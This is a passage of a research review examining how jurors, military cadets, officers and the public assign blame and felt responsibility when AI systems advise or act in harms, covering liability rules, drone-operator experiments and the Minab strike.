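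In the first round, participants gave the AI some fault in about 38% of judgements on the manuscript and the lost data, but in only 16% on the kidnapping and 10% on the diet. The researchers had written the first two stories so that the company also contributed to the harm, and the other two so that it did not. People thus blamed the AI more often when the company had also contributed, which would be surprising if they blamed the AI mainly as a substitute for the company. But the AI also does more in those two stories, which may partly explain the difference.

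A few participants blamed the AI instead of the company. One gave the AI 65% of the fault for deleting the files and saw no reason to blame the company separately, because it "wasn't directly involved in the deletion".

If the law treats the AI like an employee or a defective product, the company should have taken on the AI's whole share of the blame in the second round. In the 71 cases mentioned earlier, where some of that share "leaked" to others, it went to the user alone in 31, the victim alone in 23 and both in 17. Many of these participants had merely scaled up everyone's share in proportion. In 26 cases, however, the company received less than its proportional share, and the excess went to the user in 13, the victim in 10 and both in 3. These 26 cases are better evidence that people choose to move blame away from the company. Most participants who blamed the AI did not move blame away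 from the company, and one wrote: "If a machine cannot be held accountable, then its creator should bear the burden."

### How a few points of fault can cost the victim everything

Extra fault reduces a victim's compensation whether people assign it deliberately or it results from how the shares are calculated. In the simplest system, each percentage point of fault assigned to the victim of a $100,000 loss reduces compensation by $1,000. Some American states instead have what Nguyen and colleagues call liability cliffs, where one more percentage point of fault shifts tens of thousands of dollars in liability between the parties.

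| Legal rule | Where the cliff is | What happens there, for a loss of $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Contributory negligence | The victim has any fault | A victim at 1% gets nothing, instead of $99,000 |
| 50% bar | The victim reaches 50% | Compensation falls from $51,000 to nothing |
| Joint and several liability | A defendant has any fault | A defendant at 1% may have to pay the other defendant's share as well |
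| 51% threshold | A defendant reaches 51% | That defendant may have to pay the other's share as well |

Suppose jurors assign 45% of the fault to the victim, 30% to the company, 10% to the user and 15% to the AI, and damages are $100,000. If the company takes on the AI's share, the victim's share stays at 45% and the victim recovers $55,000. If the jurors instead divide the AI's share among the other three in proportion to their fault, the victim's share rises to 45 ÷ 85, or about 53%. Under a 50% bar, the victim then recovers nothing, even though no juror has decided that the victim behaved any worse.

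Few jurors who learned of a cliff adjusted their findings to save the victim from it, although the researchers had expected them to. After participants learned of a cliff, 10 of 258 judgements crossed it, nine of them in the victim's favour. Among those who learned only rules without cliffs, 3 of 131 crossed the same thresholds. None of the four rules had a significant effect by itself, but the combined results showed an increase of 3.9 percentage points in findings on the victim's side of the cliff (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6).

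Those who crossed the threshold did not mention the money in their explanations. One cut the victim's fault from 50% to 49% but gave the same reasons as before. Another raised the company's fault from 10% to 51% by assuming that it had given the editor reason to think the manuscript would be safe, which the story did not say. Jurors who want to protect a victim from losing the machine's share may therefore adjust the percentages without admitting why, but most will probably not adjust them.

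Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for companies and users who deploy or use generative AI carelessly. If jurors shifted fault from the AI to a user with no money, the victim could still collect from the company, as long as the jurors found the company at least slightly at fault. The proposal would not help if jurors shifted the fault only to the victim.

### Blaming something that cannot pay

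Moral criticism of a company is no weaker if people also criticise its software. Compensation and punishment are different because somebody has to bear them. A court can divide damages between two companies because both can pay, but an AI cannot. If jurors assign 15% of the fault to an AI, the court has to reassign that share to someone else or leave the victim without it.

Lawmakers can decide in advance who is liable. The European Union will apply strict liability to AI products released from 9 December 2026. A Colorado law passed in 2026 divides fault in certain discrimination cases between the developers and deployers of automated decision systems. Such rules can make a company pay even if the public blames the machine.

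Compensation does not solve the problem of punishment. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) argues that a weapon cannot replace human defendants in a trial meant to deter and to deliver retribution, and it lists the immunity of military manufacturers among the obstacles to accountability. Condemning a machine may not satisfy anyone's wish for retribution, and a court that condemns a drone will not make generals more careful.

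### Is the machine's blame extra?

For companies and other organisations, the evidence suggests that people blame the machine without blaming others any less. In Joo's only study with separate ratings, people blamed the AI more and the company no less. In the experiments by Lima and colleagues, people who blamed the machine blamed its developer at least as much as others did.

When jurors must divide a fixed total of blame, assigning some to a company's software could reduce what the company pays, even if they think no better of the company. Whether it does depends on how the law treats the software's share.

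These studies mostly test something milder than scapegoating as organisations practise it. They changed how humanlike the machine seemed, what reason it gave or whether it could bear legal fault, but none had a hospital tell the public that an algorithm was responsible. Such an excuse might work by drawing attention to the machine, or it might backfire, as the signs at Stanford suggest. An experiment could describe a fatal triage error, vary whether a nurse or an AI made it, and have the hospital's director either accept responsibility or blame whoever made the error. Participants would rate the director, the hospital and the nurse or AI separately. If the director gained more by blaming the AI than by blaming the nurse, the AI would be the better scapegoat. The same design would work for a minister after a mistaken air strike, the case with the least evidence.

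## Do people who decide with an AI feel less responsible themselves?

People who decide with a machine's help usually report feeling less responsible than people who decide alone. Military cadets who played drone operators rated themselves less responsible when an AI supported them, although their ratings stayed well above the middle of the scale. Observers do not always judge people less responsible for deciding with a machine. The few experiments in this report that compare self-ratings with observers' judgments involve small sums of money or imagined wrongdoing, not deaths.

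### Feeling responsible and being blamed

Most of the experiments so far asked people to judge someone else. People who make the decision themselves may see their responsibility differently, and this could affect how they decide. An officer who feels little responsibility for a strike, for example, may check the target less carefully. Feeling responsible also differs from expecting blame. Someone can feel responsible for a death but expect no criticism, or fear a court martial without feeling responsible.

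In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues describe a tendency called moral buffering. People may defer to an automated system because doing so lets them share responsibility with others, such as those who chose to use the system, and avoid guilt or shame if things go wrong.

Some researchers also measure the sense of agency, the feeling of causing things to happen through one's own voluntary actions. People may give flattering answers to direct questions, so researchers often use a timing task instead. A participant presses a key, hears a tone a fraction of a second later and estimates the delay. People tend to judge the delay as shorter when they acted voluntarily than when they were passive, an effect called intentional binding. If the true delay is 500 milliseconds and the participant estimates 380, the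 binding is 120 milliseconds. Researchers interpret more binding as a stronger sense of agency.

### Cadets as drone operators

In *Fire! Do Not Fire!* (2023), Salatino, Prével and colleagues tested 31 cadets at Belgium's Royal Military Academy. Each cadet watched a simulated radar display showing 100 groups of ten allied soldiers and, in about two-thirds of trials, one enemy. If the cadet spared the enemy, five allies would die. An attack killed the enemy but could also kill nearby allies, with a probability of 10% to 50% depending on their distance. In the dilemmas, 10, 20 or 30 allies were at risk. With 20 allies at a 40% risk, for example, eight allies would die on average if the cadet attacked, compared with five if the cadet held fire.

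After working with each of three levels of support, cadets rated how responsible they felt for their decisions, from −100 (not at all) to 100 (entirely). The last column covers all trials, including easy ones with no enemy or no allies at risk.

| Support | Felt responsibility | Choices with the lowest expected losses |
|---|---|---|
| Display marks the danger area | 84 | 94% |
| Display also shows the level of risk | 72 | 93% |
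| Display marks the danger area and recommends whether to attack | 59 | 96% |

Felt responsibility fell by 12 points even when the system only showed the risk and recommended nothing. The further drop with a recommendation narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.065). People may feel less responsible whenever a machine does part of the analysis, even if they still draw the conclusion themselves. That feeling may be accurate, since a cadet who no longer has to estimate the risk does contribute less to the decision.

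The machine had a small effect on the decisions themselves. Cadets attacked in 54% of the dilemmas, and the level of support made no reliable difference. But the attack rate is a poor measure of whether they followed the recommendation. By the study's own numbers, attacking was the better choice in seven of the 15 dilemmas and holding fire in another seven, with one tie, so a cadet who always followed the recommendation would also have attacked about half the time. A better measure is the share of choices with the lowest expected losses, which was higher with the recommendation than with the risk scale, but not reliably higher than with the basic display.

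The level of support did not reliably change intentional binding either. Salatino and colleagues had expected binding to weaken, because Berberian and colleagues (2012) found that it weakened as automation increased in a flight simulator. Perhaps the support changed how the cadets explained their decisions but not their immediate feeling of acting. Or the timing task may miss what matters here, because the same tone followed every decision, whether it could kill 30 allies or nobody.

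The same researchers' *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025) compared cadets' decisions without AI to those they made with an "aggressive" AI and a "conservative" one. The AIs' input influenced cadets' choices in the dilemmas, and cadets felt less responsible with either AI. The dilemmas strengthened the implicit sense of agency, whereas in the first study they had weakened it, with binding of 119 milliseconds compared with about 146 in the easy trials. This reversal is a good reason not to rely heavily on the timing measure.

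### Four seconds to decide

In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (2025), Salatino, Prével and colleagues gave 36 cadets and officers a similar role, but with civilians at risk as well as allies. Attacking could harm civilians or infrastructure, while holding fire could endanger allied troops. Participants had four or 15 seconds to decide, with or without an AI's recommendation. After each decision, they saw a picture of the outcome and rated their responsibility on the same scale as before.

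People felt less responsible when they decided with the AI, averaging 69 compared with 75 without it. They also felt slightly less responsible with four seconds to decide than with 15, at 71 compared with 73, and the gap was a little wider in the dilemmas.

The results do not support the researchers' expectation that time pressure would make people rely more on the AI. Participants attacked in 60% of the dilemmas, but the paper reports no effect of the AI or the time limit on attacks, and it does not report how often people followed the AI's advice. The drop in felt responsibility under time pressure is an average over decisions with and without the AI, so people may simply feel less responsible for choices they had no time to consider.

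The AI's effect was also smaller, at 6 points compared with 12 to 25 in the first study. The comparison is rough because cadets in the first study gave a rating only after a block of 45 trials, when they may have been thinking about the support in general. In the later study, participants rated each decision just after seeing its result, which may have made it harder to feel detached from what they had done.

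### When operators ignore the machine

Moral buffering presumably depends on users paying some attention to the machine. In experiments funded by the Australian Army, 81 trainee officers may have paid it very little attention. They played gunners protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission and watched short films of a stranger approaching with a weapon, a camera or a phone. The researchers added labels like those from target-recognition software to some of the films, and some of the labels were wrong. The trainees had to shoot if they saw clear hostile intent and otherwise hold fire.

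The labels had no significant effect on whether the trainees made the right decision. After a first round with 54 participants, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suspected that the films were too clear for anyone to need help. They darkened and blurred the films for a second group of 27, but the labels still made no significant difference.

That second result is imprecise, however. When the blurred films showed a man in military clothing carrying a rifle, the estimated chance of a correct decision in the researchers' model was 87% with a wrong label and 70% with no label. Even this 17-point difference was not statistically significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a meaningful effect.

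Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* that trainees discounted the labels because the briefing had warned that some could be wrong, or because people trust their own eyes more than an unfamiliar tool. Many trainees also said they stopped trusting the labels after noticing the first mistake.

The trainees themselves thought the labels played a larger role. After seeing a wrong label on a blurred film, they said 45% of the time that it had made their decision worse. A person might therefore sincerely blame a label for a mistake they would have made anyway. The experiments did not measure how responsible the trainees felt, so they cannot show whether the labels made anyone feel less responsible.

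### An overseer with one option left

*Don't blame me*, the 2026 study of drone overseers, shows how much choice people need before they feel responsible. An assistant left participants with six, four, two or one possible action. They watched films of a delivery drone running into trouble, such as bad weather, and then had up to seven seconds to pick an action. They could also reject every action, but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions. In the last film, every available action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced at least one failure. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that they, the system and its developer were responsible for the crash.

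Overseers with a single option felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, and those three groups did not differ reliably from one another. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ reliably between groups. According to the abstract, ratings of the system's responsibility did not change either, but the detailed results include a significant difference between overseers with one option and those with six. The direction of that difference isn't given, so we can't tell whether overseers who felt less responsible thought the system was more responsible instead.

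No action could save the drone in the last film, yet overseers with six useless options felt more responsible for the crash than overseers with one. They presumably believed that a better choice had been available, though some may also have been thinking of earlier crashes that they could have prevented. If that belief explains the difference, felt responsibility depends on apparent control, whereas the researchers conclude that people feel responsible as long as they have a meaningful choice. Observers similarly blame a car's owner more when the car has a manual mode, even if nobody had time to use it.

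This is a problem for designers because the only restriction that reliably improved the overseers' decisions, cutting their options to one, was also the only one that reduced their sense of responsibility. An overseer who can only accept or reject one action is still formally in the loop. In the triage experiment described earlier, observers gave a nurse in that position about as much responsibility as one who could step in to stop the system. A hospital that limited its nurses' role in this way might have staff who feel less responsible for decisions than the public thinks they are.

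### Sharing a selfish choice with a computer

None of these drone experiments compared a machine with a human partner. Kirchkamp and Strobel (2019) made that comparison in *Sharing responsibility with a machine*, using small amounts of real money. Their 399 participants at the University of Jena played a version of the dictator game. A dictator could choose a fair division that gave everyone €10, or a selfish one that gave €2 to the recipient and €12 to each person on the dictator's side. Some dictators decided alone, some with another human and some with a computer.

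In the shared versions, the selfish division took effect only if both decision-makers chose it. The computer chose it as often as human dictators had in earlier sessions, and participants knew this. Another participant, who had no say in the decision, received the computer's share, so the selfish division benefited two people whether the partner was a human or a computer.

In Kirchkamp and Strobel's 2018 working paper, dictators rated how responsible they would feel if the selfish division took effect. Compared with dictators who decided alone, those with a human partner felt 14 points less responsible on a 100-point scale, and those with a computer partner felt about 16 points less responsible. The 2-point difference between having a computer and a human partner could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval from 9 points less responsible with a computer to 4 points more).

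Strobel and Kirchkamp's 2017 conference abstract reports a strong effect on perceived responsibility, while the published article's abstract reports none. The choice of comparison may also explain this difference. In the 2018 results, sharing the decision had a clear effect, but having a machine as the partner had no clear effect.

Neither kind of partner significantly reduced the guilt dictators said they would feel. Dictators chose selfishly most often with a human partner and least often when deciding alone, but these differences were not significant either. People can therefore feel less responsible without a detectable drop in guilt or rise in selfish behavior.

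The recipients, who stood to lose from a selfish choice, also rated the dictators' responsibility. Like the dictators, they seem to have thought that sharing the decision with a computer reduced the dictator's responsibility, since they gave those dictators lower ratings than dictators who decided alone. They did not give reliably lower ratings to dictators with a human partner, but that group had only about 30 recipients, half as many as each of the others.

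The working paper describes the question put to recipients in one place as how responsible the dictator is for an unfair outcome, and in another as how responsible they expect the dictator to feel. If the second description is right, the ratings show that recipients foresaw that dictators would feel less responsible, not that recipients considered them less responsible.

### Excusing oneself but not others

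In *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias*, Dong and Bocian (2024) ran three vignette experiments with 1,259 participants to test whether people judge themselves and others by different standards. In the first, participants imagined that either they or someone called Alex had set a self-driving Tesla to its "Assertive" mode, and that the car had hit a pedestrian. Participants judged themselves slightly less harshly than Alex, by about 3 points out of 100. They also saw the car as more of an agent when they imagined owning it themselves.

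The second experiment comes closer to testing whether an AI's advice works as an excuse. Its 587 participants imagined that they or a person called Riley had $10 to divide with a stranger, after an AI adviser had called an $8/$2 split either ethical or unethical. In the selfish version, the person kept $8. The table shows the average judgement on a scale from −50 (harshest) to 50, combining how bad the person should feel with how much blame they deserve.

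| AI's opinion of the selfish split | Participants judging themselves | Participants judging Riley |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | −11.6 | −20.8 |
| Unethical | −18.2 | −12.9 |

When the AI had approved the split, participants were 9 points more lenient with themselves than with Riley. When it had disapproved, they were 5 points harsher on themselves. The AI's approval made participants about 7 points more lenient with themselves and about 8 points harsher on Riley. Perhaps they resented Riley for using the AI as cover, but the experiment did not test this.

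Dong and Bocian state in their subtitle that people attribute moral responsibility to AI for their own wrongs but not for those of others. Their second experiment does not show this directly, because participants never rated the AI's responsibility and the researchers inferred it from the change in judgements of the person. The experiment also had no condition with a human adviser, so a friend's approval might serve equally well as an excuse.

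The harsher judgement of Riley also needs replication. In the third experiment, participants judged a selfish man or woman who had either consulted an approving AI or decided without one. The AI's approval made them about 9 points more lenient towards someone of their own gender and 1 point more lenient towards someone of the other gender, so observers may accept the excuse from people they identify with. (The paper appears to have swapped the test statistics for the versions with and without AI, but the averages are clear.)

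### Do decision-makers get the relief they expect?

None of these experiments asked people who decided with an AI how much blame they expected from others, so the evidence about their expectations is indirect. *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, an experiment on dividing money, found that people who saw the AI as more responsible were also more likely to involve it, and that those who involved it gave less away. This is consistent with some people using AI to ease their conscience, but participants chose whether to involve the AI, so those who already planned to give less may have been more inclined to use it. In the puzzle and finance experiments described earlier, people did not seem to turn to machines to avoid blame.

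The best comparisons of how people judge themselves and how others judge them give conflicting results. In Kirchkamp and Strobel's game, with real decisions, the dictators and the recipients both seem to have thought that a computer partner reduced responsibility. In Dong and Bocian's imagined split, people excused themselves but condemned Riley. In the lending-team experiments, people assigned the employee a larger share of responsibility when the partner was an AI than when it was a colleague, even when they imagined being the employee.

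For lethal decisions, we have to use separate studies to compare how responsible people feel with how much others blame them. The American public blamed drone operators less as the weapon became more autonomous, whereas the cadets in Belgium had an AI adviser but made every decision themselves. Their role was closer to that of the judge in the drunk-driving story, whom people blamed no less for following an algorithm's bad advice than for deciding alone. If people judged drone operators who take an AI's advice the same way, they would blame the cadets no less, even though the cadets felt 6 to 25 points less responsible.

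That comparison combines different countries, scales and kinds of harm, and the cadets rated responsibility for all their decisions, not just the disastrous ones. A direct test could have operators do the cadets' task and predict how much others would blame them for each decision. Other soldiers and civilians would then watch the recordings and assign blame.

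## Would military inquiries, courts and voters judge as the participants do?

The experiments do not show whether a military inquiry, a court or an electorate would assign blame as their participants do. Participants usually read a short story in which the facts are settled. An inquiry has to work out what the people involved knew, and a court also has to apply a legal standard. Professional training may matter too. Future officers in one study followed bad AI advice less often than civilians of the same age, but the researchers did not ask either group to assign blame.

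### When the facts are in dispute

In a vignette, the researcher decides what everyone knew. Stuart and Kneer's groundwater story, for example, states that the agent knows of the risk. After a real death, investigators have to establish such facts from records and from witnesses who may have a lot to lose. They have to find out whether the operator could have foreseen the error, whether anyone had trained the operator to spot it, and whether a warning appeared on the screen and anyone kept a record of it. The answers determine what the operator had the duty and the capacity to prevent. A panel that reasons exactly as the participants do could still reach a different judgement if it gets one of these facts wrong.

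A machine can also change blame by changing what investigators can prove. Suppose observers would assign an officer 80 points of blame for a mistaken strike if the officer saw a warning that the target data were old, and 30 if the warning never arrived. Observers who think the two equally likely might settle on 55. If the targeting software's log shows that the officer opened the warning, blame rises to 80, even though observers don't think worse of officers for using software. If the log shows that the warning never arrived, blame falls to 30. A vignette experiment that tells participants these facts from the start cannot detect this effect.

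Criminal courts also have a threshold. If a conviction depends on proof beyond reasonable doubt that the officer saw the warning, a court would acquit at either a 50% or a 70% chance that the officer did. A few extra points of blame would rarely change the verdict, but a log showing whether the officer saw the warning could.

The legal question may also be narrower than the one on the questionnaire. Some scholars cited in *Algorithmic Aversion?* argue that commanders who deploy an autonomous weapon are accountable for its atrocities if they disregarded the law of war or failed to do what was necessary to prevent harm. Kneer and Christen describe a general who orders an attack on a factory, but they mention no precaution that he skipped. Participants still held him responsible when he sent the AI. A court applying the scholars' test would first have to identify something he did wrong, and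 might acquit him.

| Who judges | What they decide | What they base it on |
|---|---|---|
| Participant in a vignette experiment | How much blame each party deserves | A short text with settled facts |
| Military inquiry | What happened, and who or what failed | Testimony, orders and system records, some of them secret |
| Criminal court or court martial | Whether the accused is guilty | Evidence that must leave no reasonable doubt |
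| Civil jury | Who must pay, and how much | Competing evidence, often from experts, on what probably happened |
| Voters | Whom to elect | News reports, party loyalty and every other issue |

The mock-juror studies come closest to a civil jury trial, but their participants read a written case and gave individual verdicts without deliberating.

At least one American missile hit a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, and the facts are still in dispute. Iranian state media put the dead at 168, most of them children, according to the Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). US officials said that the Pentagon used an AI-powered program, the Maven Smart System, to identify priority targets in the campaign, as Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Maven's role in this strike is less clear. Former military officials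 and other sources told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that human analysts had missed the school. But EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site. Legislators have mostly pressed the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to him about the use of AI and a possible war crime, and senators tried to block his travel funds until the Pentagon submitted its inquiry, according to ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). In September, UN-backed experts found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. The Trump administration had by then neither directly accepted responsibility nor released the inquiry's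 findings. The case cannot confirm or refute the findings of any of the experiments, because nobody knows how the same legislators would have reacted to the same strike without AI.

### How West Point cadets use AI advice

None of the experiments discussed so far asked serving officers, court-martial panels or promotion boards to assign blame. The cadets in Belgium rated only their own responsibility. The closest evidence about professionals judging a colleague comes from medicine. German physicians gave more weight to an AI's agreement with a doctor than other German adults did, so officers might also differ from the public.

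*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) shows that future officers respond to AI differently from members of the public when making the decision themselves. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point took part in an experiment on identifying aircraft. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public aged 25 or under with some university education, who had taken part in a 2022 survey in nine countries.

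Each participant classified ten aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of the wings and tail, and had either seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and the participant could keep or change their answer. Participants also read that the adviser had either completed extensive testing and training or was still undergoing it.

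The main analysis covers the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. Members of the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0% of these rounds, and cadets did so in 3.9%. These percentages appear to include rounds in which the AI was right and so could not have misled anyone. When the researchers counted only rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, knowledge of AI and accuracy in practice rounds, they estimated about 18% for the public and 8% for cadets. By either measure, cadets were misled about half as often as the public.

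Kahn and colleagues also report that the two groups rejected right advice about equally often, in 45.1% of rounds for the public and 44.4% for cadets. These figures are harder to trust because the analysis seems to count nearly every easier round in which cadets had AI advice. That would include rounds in which a cadet had already given the right answer and kept it, which is not a rejection of the advice. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and four of the nine possible conditions involved an AI, so about 524 of these rounds should have included AI advice, and the analysis covers 516.

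Rejecting correct advice can be as deadly as following wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They write that its combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but that the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

The adviser's testing also mattered more to cadets than to the public, whose answers hardly depended on it. Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser had been tested extensively and 4.6% when it had not, and it made little difference whether the adviser was an AI or a human. If officers apply the same standard to one another, they may blame a colleague less for following a well-tested system than for trusting a prototype.

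That is only a guess, because the experiment measured reliance on advice, not blame. Someone good at spotting bad advice might be strict with a colleague who misses it, or sympathetic because they know how easy it is to miss.

The experiment does not establish that military training caused the difference between cadets and civilians. All the cadets took part in 2025 and all the civilians in 2022, so no statistical adjustment can separate the effect of being a cadet from that of the date. Kahn and colleagues argue that the comparison is still fair because the task does not depend on knowledge of technology, but they accept that the cadets' greater familiarity with AI partly reflects tools that became available after 2022. The cadets also came from one American academy, and the civilians from nine countries.

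Cadets have little experience of command, and officers later in their careers may react differently. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from whom the military will draw its generals and admirals. On a scale from 0 to 1, their trust in AI systems used in an imaginary war averaged 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. The officers also trusted AI more when it was subject to international regulation. Lushenko suggests that such oversight may help to diffuse accountability for civilian casualties, but the survey did not test this.

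Even if officers are more lenient than civilians, AI could affect their judgments of blame in the same way. Suppose, using invented numbers, that civilians give an operator 60 points of blame for following a human analyst's bad advice and 50 for following the same advice from software. If officers give 40 and 30, they blame the operator less in both cases, but software still lowers blame by 10 points. If they give 40 in both cases, software doesn't lower blame, and the civilian result does not apply to them. Researchers would need to show both versions of the scenario to both groups to tell these possibilities apart.

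### Supporting a weapon and blaming its user

Voters can judge a weapon when a government proposes to use it and again after it kills the wrong people. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, an experiment by Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, concerns judgements made before use. It found that a lower risk of error increased support for an autonomous drone, but a promise to hold officers accountable did not.

When the scenario gave no error rates, only 7% of participants preferred the autonomous drone to the remote-controlled one. Based on the paper's odds ratios, this rose to about 13% when both drones were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents, about 61% when the remote-controlled drone was slightly more likely to do so, and about 66% when it was much more likely. The last increase was not statistically significant. Many people seem to assume that autonomous drones make more mistakes unless told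 otherwise. In a separate survey, 300 Americans put the risk of misidentification at around 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the remote-controlled one.

The result for accountability is less precise, because with roughly 200 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a change of several percentage points. Participants may also have already assumed that officers would be accountable, in which case the extra sentence gave them no new information. They rarely mentioned responsibility when explaining their choice. In another survey, people who thought it harder to hold someone accountable for an autonomous drone's mistakes were no less likely to prefer that drone.

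Someone can support a weapon because it makes fewer mistakes and still condemn the commander when it makes one. Deciding whether to support a weapon means choosing between options whose results are still uncertain, so it makes sense to compare their expected harm, whereas blame concerns what a particular person did before a particular harm. Public support for a weapon therefore does not mean the public is indifferent to who answers for a death.

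The public may prefer a weapon and still blame a commander more for each mistake it makes. For example, a remote-controlled drone might hit the wrong people in 15 of 100 strikes and an autonomous one in 10. If the public gives the commander 40 points of blame for each mistake by the first and 60 for each by the second, the total is 600 points either way. The public prefers the autonomous drone, which makes five fewer mistakes, but a commander who cared only about blame would have no reason to choose it.

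Blame does not necessarily affect votes. In the drunk-driving study, the slight extra blame on a judge with an adviser did not make respondents less willing to vote for that judge. Lushenko expects political and military leaders who adopt a machine's recommendations in a failed war to face consequences, from censure to removal from office. That is plausible for a disaster that large, but the survey of officers did not test it.

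### Do judgements from before AI was common still hold?

The drone and mine-train experiments took place when few participants had ever talked to an AI system. Greater familiarity could change people's judgements in either direction. Many participants in the drone study refused to judge the machine. People who use AI at work may find it easier to imagine a machine making a choice, so fewer of them might refuse. Or they may come to see AI as ordinary office equipment and blame it less.

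The best way to find out whether judgments change over time is to repeat an old experiment, as Tacconelli and colleagues did with the chemotherapy story. The AI's agreement mattered much less to Americans in 2023 than in 2020, but the passage of time may not be the reason. The extra blame on the driver in Awad and Levine's newspaper crash story also shrank sharply when only the sample changed. Different participants can therefore change a result as much as three years of progress in AI might. To isolate the effect of time, researchers would have to recruit participants in the same way in both years.

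A newer preregistered experiment suggests that attitudes to error risk are fairly stable across countries. In *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues surveyed people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target had similar effects in all four countries, although Chinese respondents were more supportive of the weapons overall. Participants in earlier experiments were mostly American, and the enemy was often a terrorist group, which might have inflated support. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference in the new experiment. But this experiment, too, measured support, so it does not show whether older findings about blame still hold.

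Some of those findings are probably more durable than others. The difference between the human pilot and the machines in the drone study was small and depends on what people think a machine is, so a modest change in attitudes could remove it. Taking the nurse out of the loop in the triage experiment had a far larger effect, and participants judged the nurse on what a human could do to prevent a death. A change in attitudes toward machines would not be enough to remove a difference that large.
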